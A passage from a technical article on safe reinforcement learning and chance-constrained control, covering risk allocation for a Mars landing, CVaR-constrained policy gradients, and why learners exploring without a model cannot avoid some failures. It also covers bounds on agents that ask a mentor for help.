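where $x_k$ is the state at stage $k$, $u_k$ the control and $w_k$ a random disturbance whose distribution is known. They look for the policy with the lowest expected cost under a joint chance constraint like the tank's: with a probability of at least $1-\omega$, the state must stay in a permitted region $X_k$ at every stage $k$ from 1 to $N$.

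The natural tool is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last stage and finds the control with the lowest expected remaining cost for each state. It needs costs that add up from stage to stage. The probability of at least one failure is not the sum of the failure probabilities at each stage, because a second failure changes nothing in a mission that has already failed.

Boole's inequality gets around this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Let $I_k$ be 1 if the state is outside the permitted region at stage $k$, and 0 otherwise. Then

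$$P(x_k \notin X_k \text{ for some } k) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} P(x_k \notin X_k) \;=\; E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{N} I_k\Big].$$

Ono and colleagues require the right-hand side to be at most $\omega$. This constraint is conservative, because a mission that fails at two stages counts twice in the sum but only once in the probability. Every policy that meets the new constraint therefore meets the original one, but the new constraint also rules out some policies that the original allows.

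The loss is small when failures are rare and independent. If each of three stages fails with probability 0.003, the sum is 0.009 and the true probability of at least one failure is 0.00897. The loss can be much larger when one failure lasts for many steps, as with the robot that stays in a forbidden zone.

The sum also lets the method divide the mission's allowed risk among its stages, which a Tech Briefs article on the work by Ono and his colleague Yoshiaki Kuwata calls risk allocation. The stages need not get equal shares. If an extra 0.1% of risk saves 5 metres of driving at one stage and 1 metre at another, the best policy takes it at the first.

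Another approach, model predictive control, is to plan again at every stage from the latest measurement, as an operator could do with the tank schedule. It reacts to disturbances, but keeping each new plan within a limit does not automatically keep the whole mission within it. In *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, Wang and Gros (2022) wrote that they knew of no such scheme rigorously guaranteed to satisfy the mission-wide constraint.

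### The search over the multiplier

Once the constraint is written as a sum, the method adds a penalty $\lambda$ to the cost at every stage where the state is outside the permitted region. For a fixed $\lambda$, ordinary dynamic programming finds the best policy. A second backward calculation gives that policy's summed risk, $r(\lambda)$, which never increases as $\lambda$ grows. The method then only needs to search over the single number $\lambda$.

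1. Set $\lambda = 0$. If $r(0) \le \omega$, the cheapest policy already meets the limit and the search ends.
2. Find the lowest summed risk that any policy can achieve, ignoring cost. If even this exceeds $\omega$, report that the problem has no solution in this form.
3. Otherwise keep two multipliers, $\lambda_L$ with a risk above the limit and $\lambda_U$ with a risk at or below it. Try a value between them, compute its policy and risk, and replace whichever end lies on the same side of the limit.
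4. Stop when $(\lambda_U-\lambda_L)(\omega - r(\lambda_U))$ falls below a chosen tolerance, and return the policy for $\lambda_U$.

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm also considers policies that exceed the risk limit to find where the limit lies, but it has to run each policy to estimate its risk. Here the search calculates risk from the model, so it never runs the policies that exceed the limit. It also bounds how much the returned policy's cost can exceed the lowest possible cost under the summed constraint.

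### Landing on a map of Mars

The landing problem has three stages. At each stage, the spacecraft can shift its predicted landing point by a limited distance, but the manoeuvre has a random error.

| Stage | Largest correction | Three standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 3,000 m | 500 m |
| Powered descent | 20 m | 10 m |
| Hazard avoidance | 6 m | 2 m |

The later corrections are far too small to undo a typical entry error, so the choice of entry target matters most. A good target has few rocks or steep slopes within several hundred metres of it.

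The map covers 2 km by 2 km of a real site, East Margaritifer, at one-metre resolution, which gives four million states per stage. Images from an orbiting camera show where the lander must not touch down. Ono and colleagues placed nine scientific targets on the map. The cost is the shortest distance the rover must drive after landing to visit a required number of them.

| Risk limit | Multiplier | Computed risk | Expected drive | Largest possible excess over the optimum |
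|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.0160% | 644.82 m | 0.67 m |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 0.005 m |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter adds less than 8 metres to the expected drive. The multiplier is in metres, so at the 1% limit a crash counts as about 725 metres of driving. That penalty produces a risk of 1%, though an engineer asked to express the loss of a rover in metres of driving would be unlikely to choose it.

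At the 0.1% limit, the policy uses only about a sixth of the risk it is allowed. Near a multiplier of 800, the best entry target jumps from near D to near E, where there are fewer obstacles, and the risk drops abruptly, so no multiplier gives a risk of exactly 0.1%. This is the same gap as between the fast and safe policies in the coin-toss example, but here it makes the result at most 0.67 metres worse.

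Ono and colleagues ran a separate check on a path-planning problem with 50 steps, simulating each policy 10,000 times.

| | Limit of 10% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed risk from the model | 8.70% | 0.95% | 0.09% |
| Failure rate in simulation | 8.05% | 0.81% | 0.06% |

The modest difference between the two rows comes mainly from Boole's inequality. The simulated rate for the strictest limit is based on about six failures. A policy with a true risk slightly above 0.1% could easily produce six, so the simulation alone would not establish that the limit holds, but the calculation does if the model is correct.

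In 40 runs of the landing problem with randomly placed targets, the search took an average of 16 iterations and about three minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. Designers can use such a calculation to compare missions at equal risk. In a lunar version with a 10% risk limit, increasing the time allowed for the journey from 10 to 100 days permitted a steeper arrival with a smaller landing ellipse and shortened the expected drive from 676.5 to 648.5 metres.

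### If the model is wrong

The guarantee holds before the first action, and the policy does not change afterwards. The guarantee depends on every assumption in the model: the size and Gaussian shape of the errors, a map that shows every hazard, and exact knowledge of the predicted landing point at each stage. The simulations draw their disturbances from the same assumptions, so they check the calculation but not the assumptions. Ono and colleagues list handling more complex dynamics and probability distributions as work to do before anyone uses the method on a spacecraft.

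Strict limits are especially sensitive to errors in the model. Suppose a lander aims at the centre of a clear circle of radius $R$, and its error has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction. The probability of landing outside the circle is $e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}$. If the circle is sized for a risk of 1% and the true $\sigma$ is 20% larger than assumed, the risk is 4.1%. If the circle is sized for a risk of 0.01%, the same mistake raises the risk to 0.17%, which is 17 times the limit.

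Dividing a continuous world into cells adds a further error. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) modifies dynamic programming to account conservatively for this error when planning for a solar-powered rover that must drive out of the dark before its energy runs out. Kelly (2024) plans exploration of similar regions under a chance constraint and includes random faults that delay the rover, which earlier planners of this kind did not account for in advance. Both papers make the model more complete, but the bound still depends on what the model contains.

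### Learning the tail from episodes

Chow and colleagues remove the model. Their learner observes what happens in each episode but does not know the probabilities behind it. Let $G$ be an episode's total cost, which the learner should make small on average, and $C$ the total of a second cost, which it must limit. (The two may be the same.) The chance-constrained problem is

$$\min_{\theta} E_{\theta}[G] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\theta}(C \ge b) \le \omega,$$

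where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a randomised policy and $b$ is a cost threshold. The second version limits the conditional value at risk:

$$\min_{\theta} E_{\theta}[G] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) \le b.$$

To learn with CVaR, Chow and colleagues use a formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev's that turns it into a minimum over one extra number $\nu$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}E\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

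Delivery robot B, which has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 otherwise, illustrates this for $\alpha = 0.95$. The bracket equals $20 \times 1 = 20$ at $\nu = 0$ and $10 + 20 \times 0.9 = 28$ at $\nu = 10$. The minimum is 20, at $\nu = 0$, which matches the value found earlier. The best $\nu$ is the cost that 95% of episodes do not exceed.

A limit on CVaR implies a limit on a probability. If the worst 5% of episodes have an average cost of at most 3, the lowest cost among them is at most 3, so at most 5% of all episodes can have a cost above 3. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019) use this fact with a known model in *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems*. In one example, a stormwater pond overflows at five feet, and they limit the average peak water level over the worst fraction of storms, which also limits the probability of an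 overflow. Like a probability, a maximum over time does not add up from step to step, so they replace it with a sum of exponentials that is always at least as large. This makes the limit conservative, as Boole's inequality does.

### Three speeds of learning

The learning method is a policy gradient, which changes the policy's parameters a little at a time in the direction that improves the objective. In each update the learner runs $N$ episodes with the current policy. For episode $j$ it computes

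$$S_j = \sum_t \nabla_{\theta}\log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

the direction in parameter space that would make that episode's actions more likely. The environment's own probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of this expression, and the learner needs no model. For the chance constraint, the updates are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \zeta_2\,\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j\,\big(G_j + \lambda\,\mathbf 1\{C_j \ge b\}\big),$$
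$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \zeta_1\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{C_j \ge b\} - \omega\Big),$$

with $\lambda$ kept between zero and a chosen maximum. An episode that passes the threshold carries an extra cost $\lambda$, which makes its actions less likely in future. The multiplier rises when more than a fraction $\omega$ of the episodes pass the threshold and falls when fewer do.

The CVaR version also updates $\nu$. With $\alpha = 0.95$, it raises $\nu$ if more than 5% of the episodes have a cost of at least $\nu$ and lowers $\nu$ if fewer do.

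The three quantities move at different speeds. All step sizes shrink towards zero, but $\zeta_1$, for the multiplier, shrinks fastest and $\zeta_3$, for $\nu$, slowest. For example, the step sizes at update $k$ could be $k^{-1}$ for the multiplier, $k^{-0.8}$ for the policy and $k^{-0.6}$ for $\nu$, which gives 0.0001, 0.0006 and 0.004 at the ten-thousandth update. The policy barely moves while $\nu$ adjusts, and the multiplier barely moves while the policy adjusts. This separation makes the proof possible because Chow and colleagues can analyse each quantity as if the slower ones were fixed.

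Because the multiplier changes slowly during learning, the policy has time to settle on whatever is best for the multiplier's current value. If that value is too low, the resulting policy exceeds the limit, and the multiplier rises only in response to these violations.

### Buying at a fluctuating price

The main experiment is an optimal stopping problem related to pricing an American option. A buyer watches a price that starts at 1 and at each step doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. The buyer either accepts the current price or pays a fee of 0.1 to wait, for at most 20 steps. Costs are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. The chance constraint allows a total cost of 3 or more in at most 5% of episodes, and the CVaR constraint requires the average cost of the worst 5% to be at most 3.

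Chow and colleagues trained each algorithm until it converged, then ran the resulting policy 10,000 times. They compared plain policy gradients with actor-critic methods, which also learn an estimate of future cost (the critic) and use it to make the updates less noisy.

| Algorithm | Constraint | Mean cost | Cost not exceeded in 95% of runs | Mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
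| Policy gradient | CVaR | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient | chance | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic | none | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic | chance | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

All the constrained policies meet their limits in the test runs, and both unconstrained ones would break them. A chance constraint does not limit how far costs can exceed the threshold, as the last row shows. That policy keeps 95% of its costs at or below 2.3, well within the limit, but its worst 5% average 4.006, which is higher than the same average for the unconstrained actor-critic policy.

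The constrained policy gradients produce much more cautious policies than necessary. The CVaR version has a mean cost 70% above the unconstrained one and reduces the tail to 2.0, although the limit was 3. The actor-critic version also meets the limit, with a mean cost of only 1.343, so the policy gradient did not find a far better policy that the limit allowed. Chow and colleagues attribute the slack to local optimality, meaning that no small change would improve the policy, although a larger one would.

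Chow and colleagues did not compute an exact solution, which would have shown how far each policy was from the best. They describe exact dynamic programming as infeasible for this problem because the number of states grows exponentially with the horizon. But the price only doubles or halves, so many histories lead to the same price, and 20 steps give only 231 combinations of time and price. Their printed formula for the buyer's payment also does not reproduce the costs in their results. These results are therefore better for comparing the algorithms with each other than for judging how close any of them came to the optimum.

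### A guarantee that arrives in the limit

Chow and colleagues prove that, for both constraints, the policies converge with probability one to a locally optimal policy of the constrained problem as the number of updates goes to infinity. The conditions include a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters, a bound on the length of episodes, at least one policy that strictly satisfies the constraint, and step sizes that shrink at suitable rates. The actor-critic versions also require the critic's error to go to zero.

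A locally optimal policy satisfies the constraint, so the theorem's guarantee covers safety as well as cost. But it applies only in the limit of infinitely many updates. It does not bound the policy's risk after any finite number of updates, or the number of failures up to then.

The coin-toss example shows how little a user can infer from convergence in the limit. The fast policy has a risk of 0.02, the permitted risk is 0.01, and the multiplier must reach 30 before the learner's objective stops favoring the fast policy. Each update raises the multiplier by $0.01\,\zeta_1$, so if it starts at zero, the step sizes must add up to 3,000. This takes 11 updates with $\zeta_1 = 1000/k$, but with $\zeta_1 = 1/k$ it takes a number of updates with about 1,300 digits. Both choices satisfy the theorem's conditions on the multiplier's step size, and with both the learner runs a policy with twice the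 permitted risk until the multiplier reaches 30.

In practice, a user tunes the step sizes, stops training and tests the policy on fresh episodes. The evidence that the policy stays within the limit then comes from that test. Chow and colleagues also test their policies this way, using 10,000 runs, but do not report how often the policies broke the limit during what they call the tuning phase.

### Why rare failures are expensive to learn from

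Only failed episodes, those that pass the threshold, contribute to the constraint term in the policy update above. If 1% of episodes fail, a batch of 500 contains five failures on average, and the learner must use those five to determine which of its many actions to make less likely.

The failure probability itself is also hard to estimate. With $N$ episodes and a true probability $p$, the relative error of the estimate is about

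$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}.$$

To estimate $p$ with a relative error of 10%, the learner needs about 9,900 episodes if $p$ is 0.01 and about 99,900 if $p$ is 0.001. It observes about 100 failures in either case, so measuring a safer policy's risk equally well takes more episodes because the policy fails less often. Ono and colleagues' calculation for a limit of 0.01% doesn't require any failures.

Chow and colleagues' algorithm ran 500,000 sample episodes for each update in the stopping problem. A simulator can supply that many. They suggest importance sampling as a future improvement, which makes rare events more frequent in the samples and uses weights to correct for the change. It helps most in a simulator, where a programmer can change the probabilities of the disturbances.

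Later work derives the gradient directly for the probability of staying safe throughout an episode. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, from a safe starting state,

$$\nabla_{\theta} P_{\theta}(\text{safe throughout}) = E_{\theta}\big[\mathbf 1\{\text{safe throughout}\}\; S\big],$$

where $S$ is the same sum of log-probability gradients as before. They believe this to be the first explicit expression of its kind; earlier methods, they write, used a lower bound or an approximation. Chow and colleagues' update already contains much the same gradient, however. If every step in an unsafe state costs 1 and the threshold $b$ is 1, then $C \ge b$ means exactly that the episode was unsafe at some point.

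Because $S$ averages to zero over all episodes, the contributions of the 99 safe episodes to the new formula largely cancel, and what remains equals minus the average contribution of the failures. Subtracting 1 from the indicator makes safe episodes contribute exactly zero, which removes their noise without changing the expected gradient. If $S$ is about as large in failed episodes as in others, the variance falls by a factor of about 100, though failures are still scarce.

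*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by the same three researchers, replaces the first estimator with a lower-variance actor-critic version. It also bounds the performance lost by using Boole's inequality. If a policy's risk over $T+1$ steps is at most $\delta$, its expected number of unsafe steps is at most $(T+1)\delta$. Relaxing the limit on the summed risk from $\delta$ to $(T+1)\delta$ therefore admits every policy that the original chance constraint permits. If $\lambda$ is the best multiplier per expected unsafe step, the relaxation can improve the value by at most $\lambda T\delta$. The proof assumes that the policy class can represent any randomised policy.

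The same reasoning applies to the Mars landing, and doesn't need that assumption there. With three stages, a risk limit of 1% and a multiplier of 725 metres, Boole's inequality can have added at most about 15 metres to an expected drive of 638 metres. If only the final touchdown point can count as a failure, the inequality added nothing, because the sum has one term.

Chen and colleagues claim that their learning algorithm is near-optimal and feasible "on average". This is weaker than a limit on each policy the learner runs, because individual policies can exceed the limit even when the average meets it.

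### Learning safety on the faster timescale

In Chow and colleagues' method, safety depends on the multiplier, which is updated on the slowest timescale. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) instead splits the action between an emergency controller, which learns on the faster timescale and tries to keep the system in a set of safe states, and a regular controller, which tries to lower the average running cost.

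The emergency controller maximises a long-run survival rate, $\Lambda \le 1$. Under a fixed pair of policies, the probability of staying in the safe set for $n$ steps shrinks roughly like $\Lambda^n$. With $\Lambda = 0.999$ the system has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, and with $\Lambda = 0.9999$ about 90%. The emergency controller maximises $\Lambda$ against the worst possible action by the regular controller, so its protection does not depend on the regular controller acting safely. The regular controller then minimises its cost, calculated conditional on the system never leaving the safe set.

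Lin and colleagues prove that their Q-learning algorithm converges without knowing the transition probabilities, but it does not let the user set a risk limit. It searches for the highest survival rate, and if that rate is below 1, the system will eventually leave the safe set. The algorithm also has to explore to learn which actions are dangerous, and the convergence proof does not limit how often the system leaves the safe set while exploring.

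## One untested action

Like the other learners so far without a model, Lin and colleagues' agent has to explore to find out which actions are dangerous. Better algorithms might cause fewer failures during this exploration, but no algorithm would remove the difficulty entirely. A choice between two actions is enough to show why.

Suppose a delivery robot must cross a courtyard once per episode. The path around the edge is slow but carries no risk. A ramp across the middle is much faster, but the robot falls off it with unknown probability $p$, independently in each episode. The operator's risk limit is $\omega = 0.01$, so the robot may use the ramp every time if $p$ is at most 0.01.

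### Trials without a fall

The operator wants 95% confidence that the ramp is within the limit. This means using a test that would accept a ramp over the limit at most 5% of the time. The simplest test is to use the ramp $n$ times and accept it if the robot never falls. A ramp with risk $p$ passes with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the hardest ramp to exclude is one with a risk just above 0.01. Excluding it requires

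$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.07,$$

which means 299 trials without a fall. For other small limits the number is about $3/\omega$.

| True risk of the ramp | Within the limit? | Chance of at least one fall in 299 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | yes | 26% |
| 0.5% | yes | 78% |
| 1% | yes | 95% |
| 5% | no | 99.99998% |

The test often rejects ramps that the operator would want to use. Even a ramp with half the permitted risk fails it 78% of the time. The test almost never accepts a ramp with a 5% risk, but it detects that risk only when the robot falls, which first happens on average at the 20th trial.

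The operator can allow one or two falls, with the same confidence, by running more trials: 473 for at most one fall, or 628 for at most two. A ramp with a 0.5% risk passes the 473-trial test 32% of the time, compared with 22% for the 299-trial test. But the operator has to choose the test in advance. Starting with 299 trials and extending to 473 only after a single fall would raise the chance of accepting a ramp just over the limit from 5% to about 7.6%.

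The robot can keep every episode within the 1% limit even during the test. If it picks the ramp at random in 1% of episodes and takes the path in the rest, the risk of each episode is $0.01p$, which is at most 0.01 even if the robot falls every time it uses the ramp. The 299 trials then take about 29,900 episodes. This guarantee holds during learning, but only because the operator already knows that the path is safe. Algorithms that begin with a known safe policy rely on the same kind of knowledge. The robot still uses the ramp 299 times, so the chance of at least one fall is the same as in the table.

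### Risk per episode and risk over a run

A limit on each episode says little about a long run. At a risk of 1% per episode, the probability of getting through 1,000 independent episodes without a failure is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. If the operator instead wants the probability of any failure in $N$ episodes to be at most $\Omega$, the risk of each episode must satisfy

$$p \le 1-(1-\Omega)^{1/N} \approx \frac{\Omega}{N},$$

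where the approximation holds for small $\Omega$.

| Accepted chance of any failure in 1,000 episodes | Highest risk per episode | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.069% | about 4,300 |
| 10% | 0.0105% | about 28,400 |
| 1% | 0.0010% | about 298,000 |

The robot would have to cross about 298,000 times without falling to show, by trials alone, that it has at least a 99% chance of completing 1,000 crossings safely. That test is about 300 times as long as the run it is meant to protect, so nobody would do it on the real machine.

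If a run never ends, any constant risk per episode makes eventual failure certain. To keep the total risk within 1%, the risk per episode would have to shrink fast enough, for example by starting at 0.005 and halving each episode. An agent that explores a dangerous action at a fixed rate forever cannot meet this condition.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore make survival over the whole run the objective. If $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before, the probability of avoiding it throughout is

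$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

Because each factor is conditional on survival so far, the product is correct even if the steps are not independent.

### What no learner can avoid

Suppose a robot is in one of two courtyards. The ramp is harmless in the first, but in the second each use of it causes a fall with probability $p$. Until the first fall, the robot sees the same thing in both, so any learning algorithm must behave the same way in both. If the robot would use the harmless ramp $n$ times, then in the second courtyard it falls at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. An algorithm can lower this probability only by using the ramp less, and then the robot also loses the benefit of the ramp when it is harmless.

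*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an extreme case called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven), the other leads to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing indicates which is which. If an agent picks the left action with probability $q$, it ends in Hell with probability $q$ when left is the bad action and $1-q$ when right is. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so every agent does badly in at least one of the two cases.

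Most of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from any error. If a fall only scratches the robot and delays it by a few minutes, the 299-trial test is merely inconvenient. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare an agent only with the best that is still possible from its current state. As Plaut and colleagues point out, an agent in Hell then performs perfectly, because no action there is better than any other.

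*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies constraints that must hold with probability one. In its simplest setting, a learner faces a row of slot machines and must find all those that can cause damage. It plays the machines and discards any that causes damage, the first time it does so. This never discards a safe machine, and a learner that keeps playing every remaining machine eventually discards all the unsafe ones. A machine that causes damage with probability $p$ on each play is discarded after $1/p$ plays on average.

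Learning in this setting takes one damaging event for each unsafe machine. Castellano and colleagues call unsafe events during training "unavoidable" without a model, but they can limit the number of events and the length of the search. With ten machines, two of which cause damage in at least 1% of plays, their bound on the expected search time is about 1,080 plays if the learner chooses evenly among the machines on its list. But a learner that doesn't know how small the damage probabilities might be can't tell when it has found every unsafe machine, because one that causes damage once in a million plays can seem safe for a very long time.

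Detecting an unsafe machine takes more plays and more damage if some damage is acceptable, because a single damaging event no longer shows that a machine is unsafe. Castellano and colleagues then use a sequential test, which is updated with each machine's record after every play. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of damage per play, machines at 0.5% or below count as clearly safe, and the learner is allowed a 5% chance of wrongly discarding a clearly safe machine. On average, the learner then plays a machine just over the limit about 1,540 times, causing damage about 15 times, before discarding it. The learner can use this test to reject a machine as unsafe but, unlike the 299-trial test, not to certify one as safe.

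The paper extends the strict setting to Markov decision processes, where damage may come several steps after the action that made it possible. The expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe state and action is still finite, though it grows with this delay. The bound assumes an algorithm that can sample any action in any state, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible on a real machine.

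### Curiosity without end

An agent could also keep exploring indefinitely, in case it has missed something better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to such agents. It calls an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, the agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its situation at that time. This requirement is fairly weak, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by getting the most reward available from there.

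Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event, including the agent's own destruction, such an agent will with probability one either cause the event or lose access to it. Losing access means that, from some time on, the agent has no recognisable opportunity to cause the event with even a small fixed probability. When the event is the agent's destruction, they call this loss of access incapacitation.

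Suppose the agent uses the ramp 1,000 times and then never again. There is a possible world that is identical up to that point but gives the highest reward forever after crossing number 1,001. The agent must also be optimal in that world, so it cannot give up the ramp for good. The proof extends this reasoning to anything else the agent could try, so the agent tries everything that remains available infinitely often. If each attempt has at least probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

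The theorem assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that reached such a state could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that its conclusion holds for existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

The result is broad, but it does not specify whether destruction comes after a thousand steps or a trillion, and it covers only agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Incapacitation is also less alarming in a narrow machine. An overflow pipe can make flooding inaccessible to a feed tank, but the tank still works perfectly well. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about a chess program that cannot destroy itself, and they reserve the word "incapacitation" for agents that would normally be able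 to do so.

The theorem does not apply to an agent without a guarantee of optimality. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to that time never coming. At the start, trying action 1 once has an expected value of 0.5875 per step, against 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent assigns a 99% probability to action 1 never giving a reward, and another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.455. The agent therefore stops exploring, even though it may be wrong about action 1. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

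### What prior knowledge can replace

The operator needs 299 trials if they know nothing about the ramp beforehand. Suppose instead that an engineer has inspected it and concluded that the risk of a fall is either 0.1%, with probability 0.9, or 5%, with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, 15 trials without a fall reduce the probability of the higher risk to just under 5%, so the inspection saves 284 trials.

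But the 15-trial test is only as reliable as the inspection behind it, because the engineer may have left out the ramp's true risk. A ramp with a risk of 2%, twice the limit, passes 15 trials 74% of the time but passes the 299-trial test only 0.2% of the time.

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) builds prior beliefs into the agent. For each state and action, the agent keeps a distribution over the possible transition probabilities and updates it after every step. For the ramp, an agent that starts by treating every value of $p$ as equally likely has an expected risk of $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ trials without failure. The expected risk falls to 1% after 98 such trials, but the agent's distribution still gives a 37% probability that the risk is above the limit.

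For this reason, Mitta and colleagues also use the variance of the belief. They apply Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much probability any distribution can have far from its mean, to estimate the agent's confidence that the risk is below a given level. The estimate is conservative because the inequality holds for every distribution. In the ramp example, it would require about 530 clean trials for 95% confidence, while the exact calculation for this belief requires 298. An agent with more favourable starting beliefs would need fewer trials, or none if the beliefs were favourable enough. Whether that agent is safe depends on where its beliefs came from.

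If a constraint must hold with certainty, the designer can do without probabilities and only has to know what is possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* gives a formula for the smallest damage budget $k_*(s,a)$ with which an agent can safely take action $a$ in state $s$:

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s' \text{ possible}}\Big[d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if that step can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes the worst possible next state and the best action from there on. It treats an outcome with probability 0.001 the same as one with probability 0.5. The designer can therefore work out the safe actions from a list of possible transitions before the first trial. But an agent with no damage budget can never use a ramp with a 0.1% risk, which the 1% limit would allow.

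Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) also start from possible outcomes in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. They consider safe exploration "almost impossible" if the agent knows nothing about its environment. Their agent begins with a set of possible next states for each state and action, which must include the true next state. It takes an action only if every state in the set is safe and leaves it another safe action. Data from these actions narrow the sets, which lets the zone of permitted actions grow until neither the sets nor the zone can improve further. They report that the zone expanded with no constraint violations on classic control tasks.

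Their environments are deterministic, so an action that was safe once in a given state will be safe there again, and one trial without a failure can replace the 299. But if the set for the ramp includes a fall, the robot never makes that trial. Crossings by the path can narrow the set only if the designer assumes that similar states and actions have similar results. Yang and colleagues argue that the zone cannot expand without some continuity assumption of this kind.

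### Learning from near misses

A robot can learn something about the risk of falling without falling. Mitta and colleagues' agent, for example, can see which states within a few steps are unsafe, much as a mobile robot sees nearby obstacles. On the ramp, the robot could measure how far its wheels stay from the edge.

Suppose the robot's smallest distance from the edge is measured on each of 50 crossings, and the average is three times the standard deviation. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the probability of going over the edge is about 0.13%, well within the limit. The robot would have reached this estimate with a sixth of the trials and probably without a fall. But the estimate depends on the shape of the distribution far from the average, where there are no measurements. For an arbitrary distribution with the same average and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality guarantees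 only that the probability is at most 10%.

Near misses also give no warning of a failure with a different cause, such as the ramp cracking under the robot's weight. The warning can also come too late. Once the feed tank is in a supercritical state, no permitted outflow can prevent an overflow. Plaut and colleagues leave learning from bad but survivable experiences to future work, giving the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning.

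### Learning from similar states

The robot may have evidence from other conditions. If the ramp is safe at a wind speed of 3 metres per second, it is probably safe at 3.1. Plaut and colleagues state this as an assumption called local generalisation. A mentor may choose one action in state $x$ and another in a nearby state $x'$. If the robot takes the second action in $x$ instead of the first, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states, for some constant $L$.

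This assumption isn't enough by itself, even if the agent can ask a mentor who never makes a mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help on an ever smaller fraction of its steps, its probability of catastrophe approaches one in the worst case. Their construction divides the states into narrow bands, and the correct action in each band is unrelated to those in neighbouring bands. Each wrong action is only slightly dangerous, as local generalisation requires, but the agent takes a great many of them.

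With a million steps, 10,000 bands and $L=1$, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 bands remain unexplored. If it guesses in these bands, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 0.00001. This result holds however the agent chooses its questions.

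### Asking for help

Real mentors rarely follow a rule that changes arbitrarily from one narrow band to the next. A human operator might use the ramp whenever the wind is below a certain speed. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. Depending on how complex the class is, the proof may also need the states to be somewhat random instead of chosen by an adversary.

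The version in their 2025 paper works as follows.

1. Keep a weight for each rule that the mentor might be following. At random times, ask the mentor what to do and lower the weight of rules that gave the wrong answer.
2. In each new state, use the weighted rules to propose an action.
3. If the state is close to a recorded one where the mentor chose that action, take it.
4. Otherwise ask the mentor, follow the answer and record it.

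Step 1 limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and steps 3 and 4 limit how dangerous each disagreement can be. Suppose a single number, such as the wind speed, describes the state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a run of a million steps has about 32 disagreements, each with a risk of at most $0.001L$. The total risk is at most about $0.03L$, and this bound shrinks as the run gets longer, even though there are more steps on which something could go wrong. The agent asks roughly 32,000 questions during the run, or one every 32 steps.

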